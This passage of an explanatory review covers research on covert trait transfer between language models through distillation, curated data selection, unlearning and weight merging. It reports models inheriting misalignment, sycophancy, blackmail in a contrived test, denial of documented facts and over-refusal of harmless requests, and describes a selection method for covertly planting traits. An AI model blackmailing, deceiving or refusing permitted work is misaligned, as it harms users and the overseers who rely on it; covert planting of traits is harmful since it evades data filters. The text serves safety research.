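The published models also include three that should have had different random weights from the original but the same text order. Tang and colleagues found that these models' weights exactly matched the original's one step into pretraining, so they pretrained replacements.

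They also pretrained Pythia-160M again with the same random starting weights, text order and training recipe, but on 8 processors instead of 32, which changes the order of some additions and therefore the rounding. Transfer between this copy and the original was only about as strong as between models that had seen the text in different orders. Repeating the recipe evidently doesn't recreate a shared base, because that requires a copy of the finished weights.

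For a second family they used versions of OLMo, a model with a billion weights, pretrained on three different collections of web text.

Base models complete text instead of answering questions, so the researchers fine-tuned each teacher on 50 sentence openings, such as "My favorite animal is the", followed by that teacher's animal, such as "dog". The teacher then continued number lists, and the student trained on 10,000 of them. The researchers compared the probability the student gave "dog" on 50 new openings with the probability a control student gave it.

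Most combinations of settings transfer little between different models, so an average over all of them could hide real successes. Tang and colleagues instead counted what they call exceedances. For each pair of models and each animal, they trained students with up to 56 combinations of settings and ten versions of the teacher. An exceedance is a student of a biased teacher that reached a higher probability than any control student did.

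Some students would beat the controls by luck, because students outnumber controls ten to one. To estimate how many, the researchers randomly reassigned the "control" label among runs with the same pair and settings, recounted, and repeated this 20,000 times. For Pythia models that differed in both random start and text order, 5,010 of 26,879 students actually beat the controls, compared with 586 or fewer in 95% of the reshuffles.

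| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among them (points) | Largest gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pythia:** same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Same random start, different text order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different random start, same text order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| **OLMo:** same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| Same random start, different text collection | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
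| Different random start, same text collection | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| Both different | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| **Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M** | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| **Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B** | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Every row has far more successes than chance would produce. The two sizes of Pythia can't share starting weights because they have different numbers of layers, and Pythia and OLMo also differ in architecture. So the transfer doesn't require any of these shared features.

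The medians are hard to compare across rows because they leave out every student that failed to beat the controls, which was 3% of students in the first row but 81% in the fourth. They also mix animals in different proportions. Dogs transferred best and account for most of the successes in the second row, but only about a fifth of those in the fourth. For dogs alone, the median gain falls from 49.0 points with the same model to 10.4 with the same random start, and to 5.6 when both differ. This ninefold drop is much smaller than the forty-fourfold drop in the overall medians, from 35.3 to 0.8.

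A gain of 0.8 points is meaningful for these models because, before training, the small Pythia models gave each tested animal a probability between 0.11% and 1.24%. The gain was also specific to dogs in the case with enough transfer to check, where a dog-loving teacher taught a different model. No other animal's probability rose by more than 0.1 points.

Sharing the teacher's random start strengthened transfer in Pythia but made no detectable difference in OLMo. Averaged over all settings, Pythia dog students gained about 7 points more when they shared the teacher's random start than when they shared neither the start nor the text order. In both families, using the same finished model for teacher and student made by far the largest difference.

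These experiments are limited to very small models and to preferences, mostly for animals, with a few for trees and colours. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after 20 passes through the data, when the students had lost some of their general language ability. But some transfer was detectable much earlier, and OLMo students lost hardly any of that ability.

### When the student sees probabilities

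Traits crossed between models much more easily through on-policy distillation. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned teacher models on about 8,000 synthetic documents that mention the popularity of bears in passing. The students then continued ordinary text, and a filter discarded any continuation that mentioned an animal.

In 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs from different families, the student's probability of "bear" rose by at least 2 points on average, with an error margin that excluded zero. All four failures paired a large teacher with Pythia-160M as the student. In 13 pairs, the teacher made from a different model passed on more of the preference than a teacher made from the student's own base.

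In this setup, the student is trained on the teacher's probability for "bear" at every position, even if the word never appears in the text, so this result alone doesn't show that a shared base hardly matters. Tang and colleagues checked how much this contributes by training only on the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position, then repeating the run without 43 tokens that spell animal names. When teacher and student were the same model, transfer fell sharply but remained above the control. When the teacher was Pythia-160M and the student was Pythia-410M, almost no transfer remained.

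The transfer between different models seems to come mostly from probabilities that directly concern animals, so it is weak evidence that unrelated data can carry a preference from one base model to another.

Soft labels also reduced the need for data, as the noisy-inverse account would predict. A few hundred different texts, used repeatedly, gave about 90% as much transfer as 20,000.

### Good teachers and good students

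Swapping the teacher and the student can change the result a great deal. In the on-policy experiments, Pythia-160M passed its preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion weights, about as well as to another copy of itself, but received little from any of them. Among the OLMo models trained on number lists, the one pretrained on the C4 dataset was a comparatively strong teacher, and the one pretrained on the Dolma dataset was a comparatively strong student.

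One version of Pythia-160M, retrained with a slightly different learning-rate schedule, passed a preference for dogs to two sister models but picked up little from either. After long training, both sister models preferred dogs more strongly than students made from the teacher's own base. In the other 70 of the 72 comparisons, the same-base student stayed ahead throughout.

To see where these differences come from, Tang and colleagues made teacher and student from the same checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during pretraining, and repeated this with checkpoints from across the whole run of 143,000 steps. With number lists, transfer stayed weak for much of pretraining and then rose sharply, at a point that varied between models. The teachers had a nearly perfect preference for their animal long before this rise.

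They then paired teachers and students from 13 different checkpoints of the same run. A simple formula described the results well:

$$M_{ts} \approx a_t\,b_s + c\,e^{-|t-s|/L}.$$

Here $M_{ts}$ is the transfer from a teacher made at checkpoint $t$ to a student made at checkpoint $s$. The factor $a_t$ measures how well checkpoint $t$ passes on a preference, and $b_s$ measures how well checkpoint $s$ picks one up. The last term raises the predicted transfer between checkpoints close together in training, where $c$ sets the size of the increase and $L$ sets its range. On combinations left out of the fit, the formula explained 90% to 97% of the variation across thirteen sets of Pythia results. It did about as well in three of four OLMo runs and clearly worse in the fourth.

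In a made-up example, an early checkpoint sends at 0.5 and receives at 0.1, while a late one sends at 0.8 and receives at 0.9. Without the bonus, the early checkpoint transfers only 0.05 to itself, which looks like a failure, but it transfers 0.45 to the late checkpoint. The late checkpoint transfers only 0.08 back. Testing a model only on itself can't show which of the two abilities is missing.

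Numbers generated by Pythia-160M's step-85,000 checkpoint affected students made from later checkpoints more than they affected a student made from the same checkpoint. In the on-policy experiments, the ability to send traits appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and the ability to receive them appeared between steps 2,000 and 4,000.

A strongly biased teacher at an early pretraining checkpoint passes on very little of its bias through numbers, even though the model has had its random initialization from the first step. This complicates the idea that random initialization supplies the links between animals and numbers, because pretraining must build at least part of what the transfer needs.

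The strength of the teacher's preference doesn't fully predict how much of it the student acquires, either. In one set of experiments, Tang and colleagues moved the remarks about bears from the end of each synthetic document to the beginning. The resulting teacher's preference for bears was about as strong, but its student acquired much less of it. Writing the remarks in the first person made the teacher's preference stronger but its student's weaker.

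### Does the order of the numbers matter?

Tang and colleagues tested whether a list's order or its fit to the prompt carries the signal. They counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's replies. They then took lists written by the unbiased model and replaced every number with a random draw at those frequencies, which removed any meaningful order and any connection with the prompts.

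In Pythia, students trained on these synthetic lists gained 40% to 92% as much as students trained on the real ones, across four animals and three models. In OLMo, where the trait was a preference for elephants, the range was 5% to 36%. Transfer depended on which numbers were common. When the researchers kept the shape of the distribution but reassigned its frequencies to other numbers of the same length, transfer fell to nearly the control level in five of six tests.

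The Pythia figures partly reflect a difference in list length. The teachers had been trained to finish a sentence with one word, which also taught them to stop early, so their real lists averaged little more than one number. The synthetic lists had about ten, which gave each student more draws from the biased distribution. Cutting the synthetic lists to one number reduced the share for dogs in Pythia-160M from 62% to 29%.

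In earlier experiments, Cloud's team and Schrodi and colleagues each shuffled the teacher's numbers across all of its replies, which removed most of the transfer in larger chat models. How much order matters therefore seems to vary between models. In some, the numbers' frequencies alone can carry a substantial part of a preference, so transfer doesn't always require an intact sequence.

### How much a shared base adds

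Transfer does not seem to require a shared base model. Feng and colleagues trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number lists from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Llama student named cats in a few percent of its answers, having never done so in 1,000 answers before training. The Qwen student named them in 57% to 80%, depending on the LoRA settings. The earlier failure to pass a preference for owls from GPT-4.1 to Qwen now looks like the result of testing one pair with weak transfer, in one direction and with far less data.

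That is only one run per setting, but the gap reappeared with 200,000 lists and two runs per student, and it agrees with the Pythia and OLMo results. Numbers can carry a preference without a shared base, but a shared base strengthens the transfer so much that, with ordinary amounts of data, it often determines whether a tester would notice anything.

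## Traits that pass through ordinary answers between different bases

Ordinary text can carry much more of a trait between different base models than number lists do. A teacher's answers to everyday or technical questions can change the behaviour of a student from a different model family, even after a filter has removed every answer that visibly shows the trait.

Transfer of this kind is covert influence, but it can be hard to tell whether it is also subliminal learning. A hereditary trait is one that passes to the student in ordinary distillation even after a developer has filtered out the visible examples. The term describes what the developer observes, whatever the cause. Suppose Fern-Owl answers ten thousand questions about cooking and travel, and a student with another base comes to like owls. That preference is hereditary, but it is subliminal only if nothing in the answers hints at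 owls, which is hard to establish for ten thousand paragraphs of English.

### Correct answers to science questions

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, made two teachers from Qwen3-32B by training it on 22 short scenarios with opposite endings. One became more willing to put people at risk and the other less willing. They tested both on ManagerBench, where a model running an operation must choose between its goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. The harm-accepting teacher avoided the harm in 25% of scenarios and the harm-avoiding teacher in 56%, compared with 51% for the original model.

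Both teachers then answered the same science and maths questions. Tang and Yen kept only questions that every version of the teacher could answer correctly, and trained each student on one teacher's correct answers. The students, Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B and Granite-4.1-8B, all had different base models from the teachers. They generally got better at the questions and also moved toward their teacher's attitude to harm.

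Tang and Yen next looked for divergence tokens, the positions where the two teachers would continue differently. These made up about 2% of positions and were mostly ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". The researchers masked them during training, and in a separate run masked the same number of random positions:

| Student | Positions masked | Harm avoided, harm-avoiding teacher | Harm avoided, harm-accepting teacher | Gap (points) |
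|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 58.7% | 31.0% | 27.7 |
| | Random | 58.1% | 31.0% | 27.1 |
| | Divergence tokens | 51.3% | 31.7% | 19.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | None | 51.5% | 28.1% | 23.5 |
| | Random | 53.6% | 27.5% | 26.1 |
| | Divergence tokens | 46.3% | 36.8% | 9.5 |

Masking divergence tokens removed nearly all of the transfer in number lists but left a good part of it in these answers, so the rest of the text must carry some of the signal too.

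Paraphrasing didn't remove the effect either. When another model rewrote all the answers, the student of the harm-avoiding teacher still avoided harm more often in every combination of rewriter and student. The choice of rewriter also affected harm avoidance. When the Qwen2.5 student was trained on rewritten answers from the original Qwen3-32B, its harm avoidance fell 14.5 points from its untrained level if Ministral was the rewriter and rose 18.6 points if Granite was.

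Later safety training did not close the gap either. Tang and Yen used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. It made the Qwen2.5 students more cautious, but the student of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided harm in only 39% of scenarios, compared with 52% for the student of the unmodified teacher.

Teachers made from a Mistral model passed on much less than the Qwen3 teachers, though, and their Granite students hardly differed from each other. Even with the Qwen3 teachers, the students' readiness to comply with harmful requests did not consistently follow the teacher. The transfer was fairly specific to the trade-off the teachers were trained on.

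### Selecting data that somebody else wrote

A trait can also pass without a biased teacher writing anything. In the method of Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, the teacher only picks examples from an existing preference dataset. Each example in such a dataset is a prompt $p$ with a preferred answer $r^+$ and a rejected answer $r^-$. Let $s$ be a system prompt that describes the desired trait, such as "You really love owls". The method, called logit-linear selection, gives each example the score

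$$w = \big[\log P(r^+ \mid s,p) - \log P(r^+ \mid p)\big] - \big[\log P(r^- \mid s,p) - \log P(r^- \mid p)\big].$$

The first bracket measures how much the system prompt raises the teacher's probability of writing the preferred answer, and the second does the same for the rejected one. If the owl prompt doubles the probability of the preferred answer and leaves the other unchanged, the score is $\log 2$, or 0.69. The researchers keep the examples with the highest scores and train a student on them with DPO. In one demonstration, the system prompt is an instruction to answer in Spanish. The dataset contains no Spanish, yet a student trained on the selected examples answers in Spanish.

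Aden-Ali and colleagues explain this with a hypothesis about how language models assign probabilities. They propose that every system prompt has a vector $\phi(s)$ and every prompt-answer pair has a vector $\psi(p,r)$, such that

$$\log P(r \mid s,p) \approx \psi(p,r)\cdot\phi(s).$$

The trait then corresponds to a direction $v = \phi(s) - \phi(\varnothing)$, where $\varnothing$ means no system prompt. An example's score is approximately the inner product of $v$ with $\psi(p,r^+) - \psi(p,r^-)$. Few examples will be exactly perpendicular to the owl direction, even though most have nothing to do with owls.

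Aden-Ali and colleagues suggest thinking of vectors with about 10,000 dimensions. An example of length 1 in a random direction typically has a component of about 0.01 along $v$, positive or negative. If 10,000 examples all have a component of +0.01, they add up to 100 along $v$, while along any other given direction the positive and negative components mostly cancel and leave a total of about 1. No single example would look suspicious to a reader, because its push toward owls is tiny.

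These effects cross between model families. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* used the method to select data for misalignment and for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Every student model tested showed more of the trait after training on the selected data than after training on a random part of the same dataset.

Logit-linear selection influences a model covertly, but it isn't quite subliminal learning because the student isn't trained on a teacher's output. It works across model families, which suggests that different models relate ordinary sentences to a trait in similar ways. Such similarity is plausible for sentences, because their relations come largely from how people use language, but less plausible for links between owls and three-digit numbers, which seem to be accidents of a particular model's weights.

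### The dispute over phantom transfer

Phantom transfer, the variant that uses filtered answers to ordinary instructions, can also pass a preference to students with a different base model. Researchers disagree about whether the filtered answers still contain hints of that preference.

Feng and colleagues examined a published dataset from a teacher that favoured Catholicism. They listed words that point to Catholicism without naming it, such as "grace", "reverence" and "discernment", and found at least one of them in about one answer in 200. They then gave Gemini 3.5 Flash the original AI judge's instructions and a sample of the answers, all of which had passed that judge. Gemini rejected about half of the answers with a listed word and 2% of the others.

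The hints seem to matter for the transfer. When Feng and colleagues generated a new dataset and filtered it with Gemini, rank-1 LoRA students named Catholicism about half as often as before, though this was a single run. The rest of the effect might come from hints too subtle for Gemini or from something with no readable meaning. A filter can't easily distinguish between these, because a clean result shows only that Gemini found nothing.

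### Three traits in Gemini

Experiments with teachers told to love Catholicism tested a deliberately planted trait, so their results may not apply to traits that nobody planted. Google DeepMind studied three unplanted traits in Gemini in June 2026, after its interpretability team had found that filtering the training answers often failed to remove unwanted behaviour.

The first trait is negative emotion. A tester repeatedly tells the model that it is wrong, and an AI judge rates the distress in its replies from 0 to 10. The second is date confusion, in which the model doubts that the year is 2026 when asked to summarise documents from that year. The third is blackmail in a contrived test, where a model handling a company's email finds compromising information about an executive. Gemini 3 Flash shows all three traits after fine-tuning, while the open model Olmo 3 does not. Olmo's clean score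 on blackmail probably reflects weak ability, since the model almost never noticed that blackmail was possible.

To find where the traits came from, the researchers kept the prompts fixed and changed which models answered them. They drew 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's fine-tuning data and used four sets of answers. One was the original set, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, and the other three were new sets from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. Then they trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on each set.

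The student still blackmailed and doubted the date when trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, but did neither when trained on the original Olmo answers. The prompts and the student's starting weights were the same in both cases, so the answers must have caused the difference. Students trained on answers from Kimi and GLM also tended to score high or low when their teachers did.

Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the researchers switched to Olmo's prompts, and which teacher answered them made little difference. The student's base did seem to matter, because Gemini's pretrained model showed more negative emotion than Olmo's after both were trained on the same Olmo data.

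### Deleting prompts and replacing answers

The obvious next step is to find the answers that teach a trait and delete them. Google DeepMind used an AI judge to pick out the 734 prompts where either set of answers mentioned a date, and the 540 where either involved role-play. The team then trained students on different mixtures. The pattern was the same for date confusion with the date prompts and for blackmail with the role-play prompts:

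| The selected prompts | All other prompts | Trait in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Olmo's answers | Present |
| Olmo's answers | Gemini's answers | Absent |
| Deleted | Gemini's answers | Present |
| Deleted | Olmo's answers | Absent |

Gemini's answers to a few hundred prompts were enough to produce a trait, but the remaining Gemini answers also produced it on their own. Google DeepMind describes these small sets as both sufficient and necessary, but they are necessary only in the sense that replacing the answers removes the trait.

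Deleting the role-play prompts leaves the student with no examples of role-play, so when a test puts it in a role, it extrapolates from over nine thousand other answers by Gemini. Replacing the answers instead gives it several hundred examples of another model handling the same situations. Replacement therefore removes evidence for the trait and also supplies evidence against it. The failure of deletion suggests that the added evidence accounts for most of replacement's effect.

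Blackmail was easier to pass on than date confusion. In random mixtures of the two sets of answers, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share, while blackmail appeared with relatively few Gemini answers. Even Gemini's answers to 89 prompts from a safety dataset, less than 1% of the mixture, increased blackmail. Google DeepMind interprets this to mean that Gemini has a general readiness to play roles, which many kinds of answer can transmit, and that this readiness leads to blackmail.

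### An open replication, with failures

Gemini's training pipeline isn't public, so an independent researcher repeated the work with openly available models. The researcher again used prompts typical of Olmo's fine-tuning data, this time 20,000 of them, with a teacher and student from different model families.

For blackmail, the teacher was Gemma-4-31B, which blackmails nearly every time in a version of the test where its instructions conflict with the company's plans. The student was Nemotron-3-Super, which has 120 billion weights and had already received chat training. Its blackmail rate rose from about 5% to 26%, and the three training runs behind the 26% gave similar rates, from 21% to 31%. Deleting the 844 prompts related to role-play left the rate at 26%. Rewriting the answers to those prompts with Qwen3.5-9B, which seldom blackmails, cut it to 8.7%. This agrees closely with the Gemini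 result.

The second test concerned topics censored in China. The teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, actively denied about 44% of the documented facts when asked about subjects such as Tiananmen. The student, Llama-3.2-3B, denied about 1% before training. An AI judge flagged only 4 of the 20,000 training items as sensitive, and the student still denied about 35% when trained without those 4 items.

The researcher then wrote 660 new prompts about China and added them to the training data. The student's denial rate rose to 48% with Qwen's answers and fell to about 5% with answers from Gemma-3-27B, which is more honest on these subjects. It isn't clear which of the original answers carried the trait. They may have included general political content that slanted the student without mentioning China.

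Negative emotion passed from Gemma-3-27B to a pretrained Qwen model, although the student's distress was much milder than the teacher's. When trained only on answers with no detectable negative emotion, the student had an average distress score of 0.68 out of 10. With a stricter filter, which combined several passes by the judge and removed about twice as many answers, the average was 0.63. A student taught by a Llama model scored lower than both.

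Blackmail didn't pass from Gemma to Qwen3.5-9B's base model, which blackmailed in at most 1% of tests after training. It barely appeared in Llama-3.2-3B, but that student often produced gibberish in the test, so the result is weak evidence about inheritance. Nemotron acquired the habit, but almost only in the version with conflicting instructions. Date confusion went untested because none of the available teachers showed it. The Gemini models included as a check didn't show it either, so the test may have been too weak.

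Traits that depend on a rare trigger also tend to get lost when the student sees only sampled text. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) made teachers that refused almost every request containing a secret trigger. Students trained on the teachers' text inherited little of this behaviour, while students trained on the teachers' probabilities could inherit substantially more. By contrast, effects on benchmark performance passed even through number sequences. If a trigger seldom or never occurs in the training text, the teacher has few chances to show the behaviour, whereas a general tendency can affect thousands of answers.

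### Do different starting weights rule out subliminal learning?

Google DeepMind counts its results as evidence against subliminal learning because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro have different initializations. This argument is weaker than it looked in June, because *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* later found that subliminal learning can occur without a shared initialization, although transfer is much weaker. Different initializations make subliminal learning a less likely explanation but don't rule it out.

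The strength of the effect still favours Google DeepMind's conclusion. A million number lists from a Qwen teacher gave a Llama student only a slight liking for cats, while 10,000 answers were enough to preserve two of Gemini's traits. The comparison is rough because an answer can be far longer than a number list. Two Gemini models may also share more than a Qwen and a Llama do, such as much of their pretraining text.

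A better argument against subliminal learning is that blackmail depended heavily on answers involving role-play, and date confusion on answers that mentioned dates. The replication found the same for role-play with models from different companies. If the signal were an accident of the weights, as it seems to be in number lists, there would be no reason for it to be concentrated in answers related to the trait. Subliminal learning could still contribute to whatever remains of the traits after the related prompts are deleted.

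### Traces, personas and gaps

One explanation is that the filtered answers still contain very mild forms of the trait. A slightly anxious apology might score zero for negative emotion, yet thousands of them could teach a student to be anxious. The Catholicism data support this, because a different judge found hints that the first had missed. It would also explain why stricter filtering helped only slightly in the replication, since most of the additional answers removed were borderline and the rest of the data still carried the trait. But this explanation is hard to refute, because one can always suppose that the remaining traces are even fainter.

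Another explanation is that the student infers a persona. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of writers and characters, and fine-tuning may work partly by making one of them more likely, in this case the kind of assistant that would have written the training answers. The student would then take on that assistant's other habits, including ones missing from the data.

An invented example shows why deletion would do so little in that case. Suppose there are two possible personas, equally likely at first, and only persona A would blackmail. A is 1% more likely than B to give each of 1,000 ordinary answers. Together, the answers make A about 21,000 times as likely as B, because $1.01^{1000} \approx 21{,}000$. Deleting 50 of them still leaves odds of about 13,000 to 1 in favor of A. Replacing those 50 with answers that B is twice as likely to give divides the odds by $2^{50}$, about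 a million billion, which makes B far more likely. The same arithmetic applies to any explanation in which many small effects add up, so the failure of deletion doesn't by itself show that personas are involved.

The simplest versions of the persona account fit the evidence poorly. If the student just learned to be Gemini, all three traits should have followed the teacher, but negative emotion didn't. In the replication, the researcher removed every answer that mentioned Gemma, Google or related names and retrained the student. It no longer identified as Gemma but showed just as much negative emotion. A more flexible version, in which the student infers separate aspects of a character, is consistent with both results.

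The third explanation is a gap in the prompts. If nothing in the training data resembles being told repeatedly that one is wrong, the student falls back on whatever pretraining made likely. This fits negative emotion in Gemini, which depended more on the prompts and the base model than on the teacher. On its own it can't explain date confusion or blackmail, because both changed when only the answers changed. Gaps probably do help explain why deletion fails, because deleting prompts creates them. Google DeepMind leaves open whether the student fills such a gap from an inferred persona or by generalising from milder examples.

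### When distillation leaves knowledge behind

Distillation into a fresh network can also lose an ability the teacher still has. The evidence comes from research on unlearning, which tries to remove a dangerous ability from a trained model. The usual methods train the model to stop showing the ability, but the weights largely retain it, and a few steps of fine-tuning can bring it back.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, pretrained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, then tried to make it forget Korean. In their first experiment, they trained two students to match the output probabilities of an ideal teacher that had never seen Korean. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both learned to imitate the teacher almost perfectly. When the researchers fine-tuned them on Korean, the student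 that started from the bilingual model relearned it quickly, while the one that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the teacher did.

The quick student can't have got its Korean ability from that teacher. It had the ability from the start, and training it to match the teacher's outputs hid the ability without erasing it. A student can therefore inherit traits from its starting weights as well as from its teacher's outputs. Fern-Sums would keep most of Fern's knowledge even if Fern-Owl had lost it.

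The same held for realistic teachers, which had learned Korean before a standard unlearning method suppressed it. A randomly initialized student learned their English but little of their hidden Korean, and in some cases it relearned Korean almost as slowly as a model that had never seen the language. The results were similar for a model meant to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, although one unlearning method produced a worse teacher and a student less resistant to relearning.

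This is consistent with the results on hereditary traits. A readiness to play roles can show in a teacher's answers to many kinds of prompts, so a student can learn it whatever its starting weights. A suppressed ability to use Korean has hardly any effect on the teacher's outputs, which leaves a fresh student little to imitate. Distillation is a poor way to remove a disposition that the teacher displays, but it may be a good way to remove an ability that the teacher has stopped displaying.

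Training a fresh network is expensive. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried damaging the suppressed model's weights and repairing them by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N.$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to discard. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of 0.50 and a noise value of 0.2 give a new weight of about 0.21. The student then trains to match the undamaged suppressed model. More damage made the forgotten ability harder to recover, but the repair took longer. At its strongest, the method resisted relearning as well as retraining on perfectly filtered data did, and it used 60% to 80% as much compute.

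The method worked less well on Gemma-2-2B, a normally pretrained model from which the researchers tried to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and hacking. It slowed relearning, but the model's score on a general knowledge test dropped by almost 5%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model too briefly, using only 0.015% as much text as its original pretraining.

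## What merging models keeps and what it loses

Merging mixes one trained model's weights with another's, and the result often works without further training. By contrast, when Lee and colleagues deliberately damaged a model by mixing its weights with random noise, they had to repair it by training. Merging works mainly for models with a shared base, and even then a merged model can keep one parent's trait almost intact while losing the other's.

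### Why relatives can be averaged

A model's loss on a set of texts measures how badly it predicts them. To find out whether averaging two models is likely to work, researchers move in a straight line from one model's weights to the other's, $\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\theta_1 + \alpha\theta_2$, and measure the loss along the way. The plain average lies halfway, at $\alpha = 0.5$. The loss barrier is the amount by which the worst point on the line exceeds the worse of the two parents:

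$$\Delta L = \max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} L(\theta(\alpha)) - \max\big(L(\theta_1), L(\theta_2)\big).$$

If the barrier is close to zero, the models have what researchers call linear mode connectivity. Song and Zheng consider shared pretraining the most important reason for it in language models. Fine-tuning leaves the weights close to where they started, and closeness limits the harm that averaging can do:

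$$L\Big(\frac{\theta_1+\theta_2}{2}\Big) - \frac{L(\theta_1)+L(\theta_2)}{2} \le \frac{\kappa}{8}\,|\theta_1-\theta_2|^2.$$

Here $\kappa$ is an upper limit on the curvature of the loss. Halving the distance between the parent models cuts the largest possible penalty to a quarter.

This bound is a weak guarantee for anything that only one parent has learned. If one parent predicts Korean well and the other predicts it badly, a merged model whose loss on Korean is halfway between theirs satisfies the bound, even though it predicts Korean much worse than the better parent.

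### What goes wrong between strangers

Separately pretrained models have their hidden units in unrelated orders, so averaging their weights can erase a function that both models compute. In a small example, network A has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and two hidden units that copy them. It subtracts the second unit from the first, so its output is $x_1 - x_2$. Network B has the same units in the opposite order and subtracts the first from the second, so its output is also $x_1 - x_2$. In the averaged network, both hidden units equal $(x_1+x_2)/2$ and both output weights are zero, so the output is 0 for every input.

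Qu and Horvath (2024), in *Vanishing Feature*, found something similar in real image classifiers that had started from different random weights. They split the values at each layer $l$ into a part that depends on the input and an offset that the network produces even for a blank input:

$$f^{(l)}(x) = \big[f^{(l)}(x) - f^{(l)}(0)\big] + f^{(l)}(0).$$

Averaging two eight-layer networks that recognise handwritten digits produced a network in which the input-dependent part shrank toward zero from layer to layer while the offset grew. As a result, the last layers did nearly the same thing for every digit.

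Averaging two unrelated weights of similar size typically gives a weight only about 0.71 times as large, because they partly cancel. If every layer passes on 0.71 of the signal, about a sixteenth is left after eight layers. An offset added in the last layer avoids this repeated shrinking. In Qu and Horvath's merged network, most layers' weights did become smaller, and scaling the signal back up at each layer reduced the problem.

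Unrelated networks can be merged, but averaging alone is not enough. Researchers can also reorder one network's hidden units to match the other's before averaging. By combining this matching with better protection of the early layers, Qu and Horvath merged separately initialized image classifiers into one that beat both parents without further training.

Recent work on language models mostly avoids the problem. For example, *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) considers only models with a common base. *Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging* (2026) reports a partial exception. It adapts the dimensions of Qwen models of different sizes, then mixes a small share of one into another without aligning their units. This can transfer some abilities, but the results depend on the pair, the direction of the merge and the test. Because a small share leaves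 most of the main model in place, the results are only weak evidence about averaging two models equally.

### Merging methods

The formula behind Fern-Mix, $\theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_i \lambda_i\tau_i$, covers the two simplest merging methods. In linear averaging the factors $\lambda_i$ add up to 1, while in task arithmetic they don't have to. If each factor is 1, the merged model receives every parent's full change and can end up further from the base than any of its parents.

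Three other methods are common:

- SLERP blends two models along an arc instead of a straight line. For close relatives, whose weights point in almost the same direction, the result is practically an average.
- TIES discards the smaller entries of each task vector, chooses a plus or minus sign for each weight, and averages only the entries with that sign.
- DARE deletes entries of each task vector at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. Developers often follow it with TIES, a combination called DARE-TIES.

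DARE relies on redundancy in a model's fine-tuning changes. Khan, Nief and colleagues (2024) report in their survey, *Deep Model Merging*, that a model can sometimes lose 90% to 99% of these changes and still perform as well.

### When one parent's change is much larger

Suppose one parent has the task vector $(5, 0)$ and the other has $(0, 1)$. Each parent changes a different weight, so the vectors are perpendicular and the changes don't conflict. Averaging them equally gives $(2.5, 0.5)$, which has a cosine of 0.98 with the larger vector and 0.20 with the smaller. The merged model's change therefore points almost entirely in the first parent's direction.

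Averaging two models halves the change each parent contributes. If the first parent's change has size 5 and the second's has size 1, the merged model keeps 2.5 and 0.5. The smaller trait might therefore survive as well as the larger one if the two are unrelated. The difference in size matters most when both changes affect the same answer, because the larger change then has more influence on it.

TIES can make this worse. If one parent moves a weight by +0.5 and the other moves it by −0.1, averaging gives +0.2. TIES keeps the sign of the larger change, drops the smaller change and gives +0.5.

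Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, tested a real pair of this kind. They fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small chat model from Google. One learned to grade medical prompts on a four-level scale of harmfulness. The other learned to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into answering harmful requests. They then merged the two with equal weight:

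| Model | Harm graded correctly | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Grading specialist | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusal specialist | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Linear average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

Every merged model refused nearly as many jailbreaks as the refusal specialist did, and inherited much of its tendency to refuse harmless requests. The merged models also lost almost all ability to grade. They did worse than guessing among the four levels, which would be right about a quarter of the time, so they probably often refused or answered in some other form instead of giving a grade.

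The two task vectors were almost exactly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.011. In each layer, the refusal vector was four to five times as long as the grading vector. The refusal specialist had trained on about 262,000 examples and the grading specialist on about 9,000. Where the two vectors had opposite signs, TIES kept the refusal specialist's sign 73.5% of the time.

Choudhary and colleagues attribute the collapse to this difference in size. To test that, they trained a new refusal specialist on only 9,000 examples, which greatly reduced its largest weight changes, and repeated the merges. Grading accuracy still didn't exceed 10.5% with linear averaging, SLERP or TIES. It rose to 20.0% with DARE-TIES, but the refusal rate fell to 29.2%. The new specialist was also worse than the original at refusing before the merge (77.0% against 88.0%), so the experiment changed both the size of the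 task vector and the strength of the trait.

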